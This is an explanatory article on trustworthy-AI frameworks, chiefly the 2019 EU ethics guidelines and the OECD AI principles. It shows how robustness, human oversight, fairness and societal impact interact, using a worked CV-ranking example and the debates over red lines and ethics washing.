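# Trustworthy AI frameworks: how published guidelines connect robustness, societal impact, human oversight and fairness

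## What trustworthy-AI frameworks are and where they came from

Trustworthy AI is AI that meets a published set of requirements meant to make it deserve trust, whether or not people do trust it. Companies, governments, universities and professional bodies began publishing these requirements in large numbers after 2016, and the term "framework" now covers anything from a one-page list of ideals to a binding European regulation. The wording is broadly similar across frameworks. A system should be safe and hard to break, people should stay in charge of it, and it should treat people fairly and benefit society. The frameworks differ far more in who backs them and in what happens when someone ignores them.

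### The kinds of document

| Kind | Who writes it | Whom it binds | How anyone checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle list | Conferences, companies, universities, professional bodies | Nobody, or the organisation that adopts it | Usually nobody checks |
| Guideline | Expert groups, public agencies, industry bodies | Nobody, unless an employer or a contract makes it a condition | Self-assessment, if anything |
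| Checklist | Often the body that wrote the guideline | Those who choose to fill it in | The organisation answers questions about itself |
| Risk management framework | Public standards agencies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Organisations that adopt it, or whose customers insist on it | Internal review, sometimes an outside auditor |
| Law | Legislatures | Everyone within its scope | Regulators and courts, with penalties |
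| Technical standard | Expert committees in standards bodies | Those who adopt it, unless a law or contract refers to it | Tests, audits, certificates |

Everything in the table except law is voluntary on its own. Lawyers call such texts soft law. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, apply the term to the principles and guidelines of companies, research institutions and public bodies. Soft law can still have consequences, since a buyer can write a guideline into a contract and a legislature can refer to a standard. It also matters whether the writer is making a promise or giving advice. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists Deutsche Telekom's 2018 guidelines as a voluntary commitment and the Norwegian data protection authority's 2018 paper on AI and privacy as a recommendation.

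### One tool and what the requirements ask of it

Suppose a company receives a thousand applications for a job. It buys a tool that reads each CV, predicts how well the applicant would do, and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then interviews people from the top of the list.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended despite errors, unusual inputs, changed conditions and attacks. For the ranking tool, an error might be a badly scanned page, a changed condition might be a job title that did not exist five years ago, and an attack might be an applicant hiding keywords in white text. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) add accuracy, reproducibility and a fallback plan. So the same CV should get the same score every time, and the recruiter needs another way to rank applicants if the tool breaks. The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles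 that the Université de Montréal drew up with citizens and experts in 2017 and 2018, requires strict reliability and security tests before a system reaches the market. These tests must not damage anyone's quality of life or reputation, which seems to rule out trying an unfinished ranking tool on real applicants.

Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct, override or stop a system. The person with that job is the overseer, here the recruiter. Under the Montréal Declaration, a human being must take the final decision wherever it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, "where time and circumstance permit". Hiring surely affects a person's life. Whether one recruiter with a thousand CVs has the time is less clear, and the clause leaves an employer plenty of room to argue that she does not. Even with time, she may fall into automation bias,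 people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it. A recruiter who may override the ranking but never does is an overseer in name only. (A later section takes up the experiments on how common this is.)

The European guidelines distinguish substantive fairness, which concerns how benefits, burdens and errors fall on people, from procedural fairness, which is the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. A published summary of the guidelines, *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), places non-discrimination and equal access to goods and services under substantive fairness. According to the summary, procedural fairness depends on human oversight, accountability and decisions that people can understand. In the hiring case, substantive fairness would mean, for instance, that the tool's mistakes do not push qualified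 women below equally qualified men. Procedural fairness would mean that a rejected applicant can find out that a tool ranked her, learn the main factors, and get a person to look again.

Herrmann (2024) pointed out in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* that fairness matters most for people who do not use the system themselves and so have only a passive role in it. A job applicant assessed by a recruiter's screening tool, for example, cannot switch it off as the recruiter can. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, treats fairness as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people can agree on what it means in the abstract but disagree about how to achieve it. Even the statistics used to compare a tool's treatment of two groups can conflict.

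Societal impact covers effects beyond the user, on institutions, democracy, work, social relations and the environment. If most employers in a city buy the same ranking tool, an applicant with a wrongly low score loses the chance at more than one job. Recruiters may also forget how to assess CVs. In *AI4People*, a European synthesis of earlier principle lists, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) warned that loss of skill in fields such as medical diagnosis and aviation could leave society exposed when an AI system malfunctions or is attacked. Hiring carries the same risk on a smaller scale, because the fallback plan assumes recruiters can still rank applicants by hand.

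A single fault can involve all of these requirements. Suppose the maker trained the tool on the records of past employees, nearly all of whom studied in one country and worked without a break. Of the thousand applicants, 900 have similar CVs, while the other 100 studied abroad or spent years caring for a parent. If the tool makes a serious mistake on 5 percent of the familiar CVs and 40 percent of the unfamiliar ones (both figures are invented), it makes 45 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. The overall error rate is 8.5 percent, so the vendor can advertise accuracy above 91 percent.

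An engineer would call this a robustness problem, because performance collapses on unusual inputs. It is equally a problem of substantive fairness, because a tenth of the applicants, made up of migrants and carers, bear nearly half of the mistakes. The oversight problem is worse. The recruiter is supposed to catch mistakes, but a wrongly low score sends the CV to the bottom of the list. A busy recruiter doesn't look there, so the applicants who most need a second reading are the least likely to get one.

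Fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the others. The maker could have the tool flag unfamiliar CVs and send them to the recruiter in a separate pile. That would help with robustness and give the overseer specific cases to review, but it would put migrants and carers through a different process from everyone else, which they might reasonably object to.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude one party has towards another, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) traces this distinction to philosophy and psychology and adds that both depend on the task. For example, a recruiter may sensibly trust an AI hiring tool to notice a missing certificate but not to judge a change of career.

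In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture to auditors, the philosopher Onora O'Neill explained why the distinction matters in practice. She argued that trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed, and that people misplace it in both directions. Investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. Opinion polls measure only the attitude. A 2007 poll found that 90 percent of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent trusted journalists, but those figures do not help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor. It is much harder to find out who deserves trust, because people who do not deserve it have to hide that fact. Outsiders therefore need indirect evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, and audits can supply some of it.

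On this view, a framework that sets out to raise trust in AI has the wrong target, because a vendor can raise trust with advertising. The recruiter and the applicant need evidence about the tool that they can use, and O'Neill was not optimistic that they would get it. She observed that reported trust had fallen during two or three decades of heavier accountability in public life. She attributed this partly to real malpractice and partly to reporting systems that gave non-experts nothing they could use to judge. Box-ticking could even make the underlying work worse. Her evidence was only that the two trends coincided, and she called for proper research, but the same worry applies to any AI checklist that an organisation fills in about itself.

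Later writers on AI have mostly kept the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) argues that users must calibrate their trust, so that they neither distrust a trustworthy system nor trust an untrustworthy one. Automation bias is one failure of calibration. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which people's expertise and personality traits predicted how far they trusted AI, so some recruiters will be suspicious of even an excellent tool.

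There is less agreement on what trustworthiness consists of. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats reliability, meaning correct functioning over time, as its engineering core, surrounded by social requirements such as accountability, privacy and human oversight. It also quotes a 2022 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines trustworthiness as the ability "to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The requirement of verifiability is close to what O'Neill wanted, but stakeholders' expectations can conflict, since the employer expects good hires quickly and the applicant expects a careful reading. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found seven conceptions of trustworthiness in use. The sharpest tension was between scholars who base trustworthiness on being able to see how a system works and those who base it on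 demonstrated performance, even if the system is opaque.

### The principle lists of 2016–2018

The frameworks began as lists of principles. In December 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with over 400,000 members, issued the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long discussion document by more than a hundred contributors. It opened with principles on human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. IEEE's committees also listed problems that would apply to the hiring tool, including data biases that disadvantage certain groups, inconsistent oversight of algorithms, and the difficulty of reaching a correct level of trust. IEEE intended the document to inform its formal standards from the start, and by publication it had approved three standards projects, on ethical design processes, transparency and data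 privacy.

A month later, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on 23 principles. New Atlas reported that the organisers kept a point only if 90 percent of the participants accepted it. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover topics from research funding to superintelligence. Under these principles, systems should be safe and secure throughout their working life, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", and benefits should be widely shared. Robustness is named only in a research question about how to build systems that don't malfunction or get hacked. None of the 23 mentions discrimination, so an employer would find nothing specific in them about the migrants and carers at the bottom of the ranking.

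The Montréal Declaration began in November 2017 with seven values proposed by the Université de Montréal, which then consulted more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested parties and held about fifteen deliberative workshops. The final declaration has ten principles. Solidarity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability were added during the consultation. The reliability tests appear under caution, which the final text calls prudence. The equity principle forbids systems that create, reinforce or reproduce discrimination.

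By 2018 there were enough lists of AI principles to compare. Floridi and colleagues took six of them, including Asilomar, a draft of Montréal and the second version of IEEE's document, and counted 47 principles. They sorted these under the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. They chose medicine because they thought it was the branch of applied ethics closest to the ethics of digital technology. They added a fifth principle, explicability, to cover how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Without knowing both, they argued, nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm, make an informed choice to delegate a decision to it, or hold anyone to account for an unjust result.

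The medical analogy fits less well for autonomy. Floridi and colleagues asked whether people are the patient or the doctor, and answered that they could be either. In medicine, autonomy belongs to the patient, who may refuse treatment. For AI, Floridi and colleagues recast it as the power to decide which decisions to hand over and to take them back later. In the hiring case, the employer has that power. The applicant, who is much nearer to being the patient, has no say in the delegation and must rely on justice and explicability instead.

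### What 84 guidelines had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents, a much larger set than the earlier six texts. Vayena had also worked on AI4People. Ethics guidelines do not appear in scholarly databases, so they searched four web pages that collect links to them, ran six keyword searches on Google, followed citations, and watched for new texts until 23 April 2019. Of the 84 documents, 88 percent dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. One researcher tagged the texts line by line, and two then grouped the tags into eleven principles.

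| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, equality, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
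| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, and only the first five appeared in more than half. Beneficence and autonomy, two of the four medical principles, did not, so the medical scheme fits the wider field less well than it fitted the six lists. The counts record only whether a document mentions a principle, and a short company statement counts as much as the Montréal Declaration. The researchers accepted only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which excluded documents published solely in Chinese or Spanish. The United States and the United Kingdom together supplied 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had a document of its own.

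Jobin and colleagues found that documents using the same words disagreed about what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to carry them out. Calls for transparency ranged from disclosing that AI is in use to publishing source code. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical fixes. The fairness row counts both substantive and procedural fairness, so its 68 documents did not all call for the same thing. Companies referred to discrimination markedly less often than to fairness or unwanted bias. Hardly any document defined responsibility, and different documents assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or industry as a whole. Many documents, especially those from companies, called for more trust in AI, while a few warned that public trust might weaken scrutiny of the people who make it.

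Some of the proposed measures also conflicted with each other. Larger and more varied datasets were a common remedy for bias, and they would probably help the hiring tool handle unfamiliar CVs. But this means collecting more people's CVs, while other guidelines, or other parts of the same ones, recommended giving individuals more control over their data. The documents gave little guidance on which principle should take priority.

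The table has no separate row for robustness or human oversight. Safety and security fall under non-maleficence, and oversight appears in several places as a means to another end. Jobin and colleagues concluded that the guidelines had failed to match their principles with actionable requirements, and they urged a shift from writing principles to putting them into practice. One of the newest documents in their collection, the European guidelines of April 2019, had already begun this shift by setting out seven requirements, including technical robustness and human oversight.

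## The European guidelines of 2019 and their seven requirements

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked them to write ethics guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, and a separate report advising EU institutions and governments on policy and investment. The group included computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, company staff, trade unionists and consumer advocates. It published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final, non-binding version on 8 April 2019.

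Smuha (2019), who coordinated the work on the guidelines for the Commission, described it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission wanted one framework that organisations in Europe could apply, in place of the growing number of lists of principles. The guidelines therefore start with abstract rights and end with questions that a project team can answer.

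### From three components to a list of questions

According to the guidelines, AI is trustworthy when the system and the people and processes around it are lawful, ethical and robust. The group assumed that everyone would obey existing law and gave guidance only on ethics and robustness, so an employer could work through the entire document and still not know whether data protection law allows its CV-ranking tool. The group also warned that obeying the law is not enough, because laws can lag behind technology or differ from ethical norms.

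Besides technical robustness, the guidelines ask for social robustness, which means that a system avoids unintended harm in the setting where people use it. A ranking tool could score every CV exactly as designed and still lack social robustness. For example, applicants might learn that gaps in employment lower their scores, and some might start hiding illnesses or putting off parental leave.

The guidelines place four principles below the components, which the group drew from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and human rights law. Respect for human autonomy means that people keep control over their own lives and that AI does not unjustifiably deceive or manipulate them. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm and requires extra care for vulnerable people. Fairness has the substantive and procedural sides described earlier. Explicability requires openness about a system's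 purpose and, as far as possible, an explanation of its decisions, with more explanation where a mistake would do more damage. These are four of the five AI4People principles under slightly different names.

The seven requirements derive from the four principles. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019), an assessment for the Centre for European Policy in Freiburg, traces the connections.

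| Requirement | Principle behind it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | Fundamental rights, informed choice, human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Resilience to attack, fallback plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data |
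| Transparency | Explicability | Traceability, explanation, telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, involving the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy |
| Accountability | Fairness | Audits, reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, redress |

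The table lists technical robustness but not social robustness. The closest requirement is societal and environmental well-being, which covers effects on social relationships, institutions and elections. A company whose engineers work on technical robustness, but which does not address these social effects, has dealt with only half of the component called "robust".

The guidelines include an assessment list that turns each requirement into questions for developers and deployers. The questions include who the human in control is and when that person can intervene, whether there is a procedure for safely aborting an operation, which definition of fairness the team chose, and whether the system might cause job losses. Organisations answer the questions themselves, and nobody checks the answers. Smuha reported that the group had wanted to test the list on real cases before publishing it but ran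 out of time. The Commission therefore ran a pilot with a survey and interviews from June to December 2019, and the group issued a revised list in July 2020.

### How the requirements depend on each other

The guidelines name three modes of human oversight. "Human in the loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. "Human on the loop" means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor its operation afterwards. "Human in command" means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. That person can decide not to use the system, set how much discretion its users have, or make sure someone can override its decisions.

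In the hiring case, one employer could use all three modes of oversight at once. A recruiter in the loop could step in on each of the thousand rankings. A recruiter on the loop would help specify the tool and then monitor its results, perhaps by checking every month how many career-changers reach an interview. Management would probably be in command, and might let the tool sort applications for warehouse jobs but not for senior posts.

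The European definition of "on the loop" is slightly unusual because it places human intervention in the design phase and leaves only monitoring for later, whereas the phrase usually means that a supervisor can interrupt a running system. All three definitions describe only a capability, so the recruiter who never overrides the ranking still counts as a human in the loop. The assessment list partly makes up for this because it includes a question about safeguards against over-reliance on the system, also known as automation bias.

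A single rule connects oversight to robustness. Other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 2018) had a slightly different rule, which tied testing to how much autonomy the organisation gives the system.

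The change matters for tools that only give advice. A CV-ranking tool has little autonomy because it makes no hiring decisions, so under the draft rule its maker could have argued for light testing. But a recruiter with one eight-hour day to review a thousand CVs has less than 29 seconds for each. She can exercise very little oversight, so the final rule calls for more testing. The final rule seems better because it depends on what the overseer can do.

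However, the rule only ranks systems and does not specify how much testing any level of oversight requires. Testing is also an imperfect substitute for a person, because testers look for the failures they have thought of, while an attentive overseer may notice one that nobody expected. Gasparotti and Hoffmann found the same gap in two of the requirements. The guidelines do not define how much discretion a human should have, and they ask for safety in proportion to risk without setting any standard. Gasparotti and Hoffmann argue that this encourages companies to play down their systems' risks so that they can meet their own minimal standards.

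Robustness also depends on oversight. One fallback plan the guidelines suggest is for the system to stop and ask for a human operator before continuing. If the ranking tool cannot read a CV's format, for example, it passes the file to the recruiter. This works for ten files a day, but if the tool fails on half of the applications, the recruiter has to rank five hundred CVs by hand, which leaves her little time for oversight when the organisation most needs it.

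The procedural side of fairness depends on accountability, because a person who contests a decision must know who is accountable for it. A rejected applicant might have a complaint against the vendor that built the model, the manager who decided to interview only the top fifty, or the recruiter who skimmed her CV. Until someone tells her which of them caused the rejection, she can make little use of her right to contest it. The accountability requirement therefore covers audits and redress. The draft sensibly suggested that money may settle a wrongly refused medicine claim, but that an explanation and an apology might be at least as important to a victim of discrimination.

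Gasparotti and Hoffmann noted that the guidelines allow a company to be audited without disclosing its intellectual property. An applicant may then learn that an auditor approved the tool, but not what the auditor saw. In Onora O'Neill's terms, the applicant gets indirect evidence, and its value depends on how good the auditor is.

In the draft, the group also tied fairness to robustness, writing that results nobody can reproduce may lead to unintended discrimination, and that tampering with data can do the same. If the ranking tool gives the same CV a different score on Tuesday than on Monday, the employer cannot tell whether two applicants' scores differ because of their qualifications or because of the day they were scored. The employer also cannot show a court that the difference had nothing to do with sex or origin.

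Under the requirement on societal and environmental well-being, society at large, other sentient beings and the environment are stakeholders throughout a system's life, and the European Commission's summary adds future generations. Another requirement calls for involving stakeholders in design. It is hard to see how a company would consult people who are not yet born, and Gasparotti and Hoffmann doubted that it could involve even all the living people a system affects. They also found "societal well-being" unclear, and gave the example of an AI system that interviews job applicants with less discrimination than human managers do, but leads to some of those managers losing their jobs. The fairness requirement supports using the system, but the assessment list treats job losses as a risk to counteract, and the guidelines do not settle which consideration should take priority.

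### The procedure for trade-offs

The group expected such conflicts. In the draft, it wrote that there was "no set way" to deal with trade-offs between principles, and suggested going back to the EU treaties and bringing in an ethics expert. Several commenters asked for more guidance, according to Smuha, and the group added a procedure under the accountability requirement.

1. Identify the interests and values that the system affects.
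2. Where they conflict, acknowledge the trade-off openly and evaluate the risk it poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights.
3. If no option is ethically acceptable, do not develop, deploy or use the system in that form.
4. Otherwise choose, give reasons and document the decision.
5. Remain accountable for the choice, and keep reviewing whether it is still appropriate.

Some rights are exempt from balancing altogether. The guidelines call certain fundamental rights absolute and give human dignity as the example.

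The group's example of a conflict is predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. It may reduce crime, which serves the prevention of harm, but it may involve surveillance that restricts liberty and privacy, which the group placed under autonomy. The guidelines don't develop the example further, so the following case is invented. A city's police force wants software that scores individual residents on their likelihood of committing burglary, using arrest records, social media posts and data on who lives with whom. Officers would visit the people with the highest scores.

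At the first step, the force lists residents who fear burglary, people who would receive visits though they have done nothing, and the relatives whose records feed the scores. At the second, it weighs the burglaries it expects to prevent against the intrusion. It might conclude that scoring people by their associates is unacceptable. The words "in that form" then matter, because the force can propose a different version. It could forecast streets instead of people, drop the social media data and delete its forecasts after a month. The procedure would start again with a milder conflict. If the force went ahead, it would record its reasons and review the results after, say, six months.

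This is a reasonable way to organise a discussion, and a force that followed it honestly would probably build something less intrusive than its first idea. But the procedure leaves the hardest questions open, including how many unjustified visits are acceptable for each burglary prevented. The force proposes the system, benefits from it and judges whether the trade-off is acceptable. The group called for "accountable deliberation" on such tensions but did not specify who should deliberate or whether anyone could overrule the police. The force also does not have to publish its reasons. Gasparotti and Hoffmann thought that developers should tell the public how they resolved a trade-off, and that the guidelines should have included worked solutions or examples.

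The exemption for human dignity does not settle the case either, because there is no test for what violates dignity. One side could argue that a police visit prompted by a cousin's arrest treats a person as a data point and so violates her dignity. The police could reply that a polite visit does not violate her dignity.

The example also leaves out fairness. Arrest records partly reflect where officers have patrolled. If the software sends officers back to the same districts, they will record more offences there, and the new records will raise residents' scores. The harms of surveillance would then fall mainly on a few neighbourhoods, while the whole city benefited from any drop in burglary. A police force that relied only on the guidelines' example to identify conflicts could miss this conflict.

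### From the December draft to the final text

The draft had two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and placed legal obligations and ethical principles together in the first. Commenters objected that this blurred the difference between legal requirements and ethical recommendations. Some suspected that it would help companies offer ethics as a substitute for regulation. Smuha recounted that the group set up a small legal task force to review the text, and one result was the separate lawful component. The final guidelines also added a social side to robustness.

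The draft listed ten requirements in alphabetical order to show that all were equally important. The final guidelines merged eight of them into four: robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, non-discrimination with "design for all", and human autonomy with human oversight. Transparency and accountability stayed as they were. Only societal and environmental well-being had no counterpart among the ten, although the draft had mentioned the environment and democracy under its principles. Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a comparison from a law firm's blog, describes the final framework as more streamlined than the draft and more detailed on how competing requirements might fit together.

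The group dropped beneficence, the duty to do good, from the principles. Smuha named it among the most controversial points in the group but did not give the arguments on either side. Without it, the framework mostly constrains AI and gives less guidance on what AI is for, although the well-being requirement keeps some of the idea. The group also dropped the slogan Trustworthy AI "made in Europe", because commenters wanted the framework to cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it was made.

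Some provisions became weaker in the final text. The draft had given consumers and users of AI a right to opt out and a right of withdrawal. In the final text, users should be able to ask for a human instead of a machine where this is necessary to comply with fundamental rights. The draft also stated that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final text omits this sentence and allows scoring with a clear justification and proportionate, fair measures, though it describes large-scale scoring of people's moral character as a danger to their freedom.

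The members argued longest about long-term risks. The draft had a section on artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and general-purpose AI that improves itself without supervision, and it recorded that the members disagreed about these risks. According to Smuha, they argued about them until the last hour of the last meeting. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, reported that two of them, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The final guidelines keep a short paragraph that calls for regular assessment of longer-term concerns, although the article reported that the section had disappeared completely. The named scenarios moved to a footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic.

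### Whether trust is the right frame

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, objected to the project's central idea during the consultation. In AlgorithmWatch's response to the draft, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, Loi (2019) asked what makes AI trustworthy beyond being reliable and ethical. If nothing else does, an ordinary code of ethics would be enough. Loi also found the draft vague about who is supposed to trust whom. Engineers and users trust a system in different ways, and the draft did not make clear whether it meant trust in the software or in the people behind it.

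He also raised a problem with software that changes. A vendor may retrain its ranking tool every month on new data. A recruiter who came to trust the January version may have no reason to trust the June one. At some point retraining produces in effect a different tool, and the draft gave no way to tell when.

Loi argued that trust and transparency are in tension. To trust someone is partly to rely on them without checking, whereas the draft presented transparency as the way to build trust. Transparency is still useful, he argued, because most people will never inspect an algorithm, and their trust is well placed only if a more competent and sceptical minority can inspect it for them. In the hiring case, a technical report on the ranking tool would mean little to most applicants, but it could be very useful to a trade union's statistician.

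Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Smuha answered that the final text deals with this. It includes a new passage explaining that trustworthiness concerns the system in its whole context, including the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it. This is a fair reply to Metzinger and to Loi's question about who is to be trusted, since a patient who trusts a hospital is also trusting a combination of people, procedures and machines. It is a weaker reply to Loi's other question, because it remains hard to name anything a system would need to be trustworthy beyond the three components of law, ethics and robustness. "Trustworthy" is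 a useful label for the package because governments and companies both like it, but it adds no requirement to the existing seven.

Some of Loi's more technical criticism also applies to the final text. The draft called for the "positives and negatives" of AI to be evenly distributed, which he pointed out could mean several things. For prisoners seeking parole, it could mean that men and women have the same chance of release, or that men and women who would not reoffend have the same chance. If the groups reoffend at different rates, satisfying such conditions means giving up predictions that are equally likely to be correct for both. The final text acknowledges that fairness has many interpretations, and under the assessment list, the organisation picks a working definition and states whether it considered others. Whoever fills in the list therefore chooses between conflicting fairness measures,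 a choice on which Loi had wanted public institutions to give guidance.

### Red lines and ethics washing

Metzinger's main complaint was political. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After holding workshops, they proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, the automated identification of people by their faces, and the use of AI systems without telling people that they are AI. Industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology industry association, had made sure that neither did. The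 head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. The draft published in December already listed these areas as "critical concerns", so at least some of the softening happened within the group before then.

The group's composition made the complaint plausible. Loi counted 24 business representatives, 17 academics, five people from civil society and six others. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from industry once they included lobby associations, and only four experts in ethics.

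Metzinger called the result ethics washing. He argued that companies organise ethical debates to postpone or prevent laws, so that their business can go on undisturbed while the debate continues. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported his call for universities to take the debate out of industry's hands. Yet in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger described the guidelines as a compromise of which he was not proud, but still the best in the world on the subject.

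Smuha defended the process by pointing out that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Every member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none did, so Metzinger signed too. On the most heated questions, such as beneficence and long-term risks, the group often did not split between industry and everyone else. Smuha also noted that the Commission had ordered non-binding guidelines and that an expert group has no power to make law. Plenty of EU law already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a pause on new rules.

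Her argument from consensus is weaker than it looks, because a rule that stops one faction from imposing its views also makes it easy for a faction to block what it dislikes. Half the group could block a list of prohibitions. The group's rules did allow a vote if consensus failed, but industry held about half of the seats, so supporters of red lines had little reason to call one. The lack of dissents shows that members preferred this text to none, as Metzinger himself said.

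He overstated his case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. It exempts human dignity from balancing and tells organisations not to proceed where no acceptable trade-off exists. But the group did remove the list of specific uses to be banned outright. A ban on scoring citizens would have forced the police force in the earlier example to stop, whereas the trade-off procedure requires it to write down its reasons.

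The charge of delay is easier to check. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group had interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of missing the deadline for the guidelines, which suited companies that wanted no new laws. But the group published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. In them, the same 52 people, including the industry members, called on the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for systems that significantly affect people's lives. Smuha relied heavily on this second report, and it is her best evidence, since a group that only wanted to prevent new laws would hardly have written it.

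Civil society members had pushed in that direction from the start. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a staff member in the group, supported the group's aims but insisted that the guidelines could only be a first step. The Commission's next step was a White Paper on AI, published in February 2020. Two months later, two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own advisers. Binding law followed in the EU AI Act. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal site In Principle, traces the Act's mandatory human oversight to the principle of autonomy in the 2019 guidelines.

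## International principles and assessment checklists from 2019 onward

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the European guidelines appeared. More than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities had prepared it over four meetings. The standard is an OECD recommendation, so it has no legal force, but the countries that sign up make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024) reports 47 adherents, including the European Union.

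### The OECD principles and their 2024 revision

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles. The first covers inclusive and sustainable growth and people's well-being, and the second combines human-centred values with fairness. The other three cover transparency, robustness (together with security and safety) and accountability. Human oversight has no principle of its own, and in 2019 it appeared only in the second, which said that organisations developing or operating AI should adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The words "such as" meant that an organisation could in theory have chosen a different safeguard.

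Ministers revised the text in May 2024, partly because of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and extended the safeguard to misuse and to uses outside a system's intended purpose. If an employer buys the CV-ranking tool for recruitment and later uses it to decide whom to make redundant, someone should be able to notice this and step in under the revised wording.

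The revision also placed a form of control under robustness. Mechanisms should ensure that a system can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. The OECD's introduction to the revised text describes this as happening "by human interaction", but the clause itself doesn't include those words. An automatic cut-off that disables the ranking tool when its error rate jumps would seem to satisfy the clause, even if no recruiter could override the tool.

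The principle an overseer relies on makes a practical difference. If a CV-scoring tool starts giving every CV the same score, the robustness clause plainly applies. But if it works as its maker intended and marks applicants down for years spent caring for a parent, the employer may not consider its behaviour undesired. Those applicants then depend on the safeguard under human rights and fairness, which gives organisations more room to decide what is appropriate.

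The OECD's 2019 text listed bias under robustness, alongside safety and digital security, as a risk that organisations should manage throughout a system's life. In 2024 the OECD moved risk management, including bias, and traceability to accountability, which it considered more suitable. This makes it clearer who has to answer for a biased system, but the older arrangement was arguably more useful to engineers, since a single test of a hiring system on unfamiliar CVs can reveal both weak robustness and bias.

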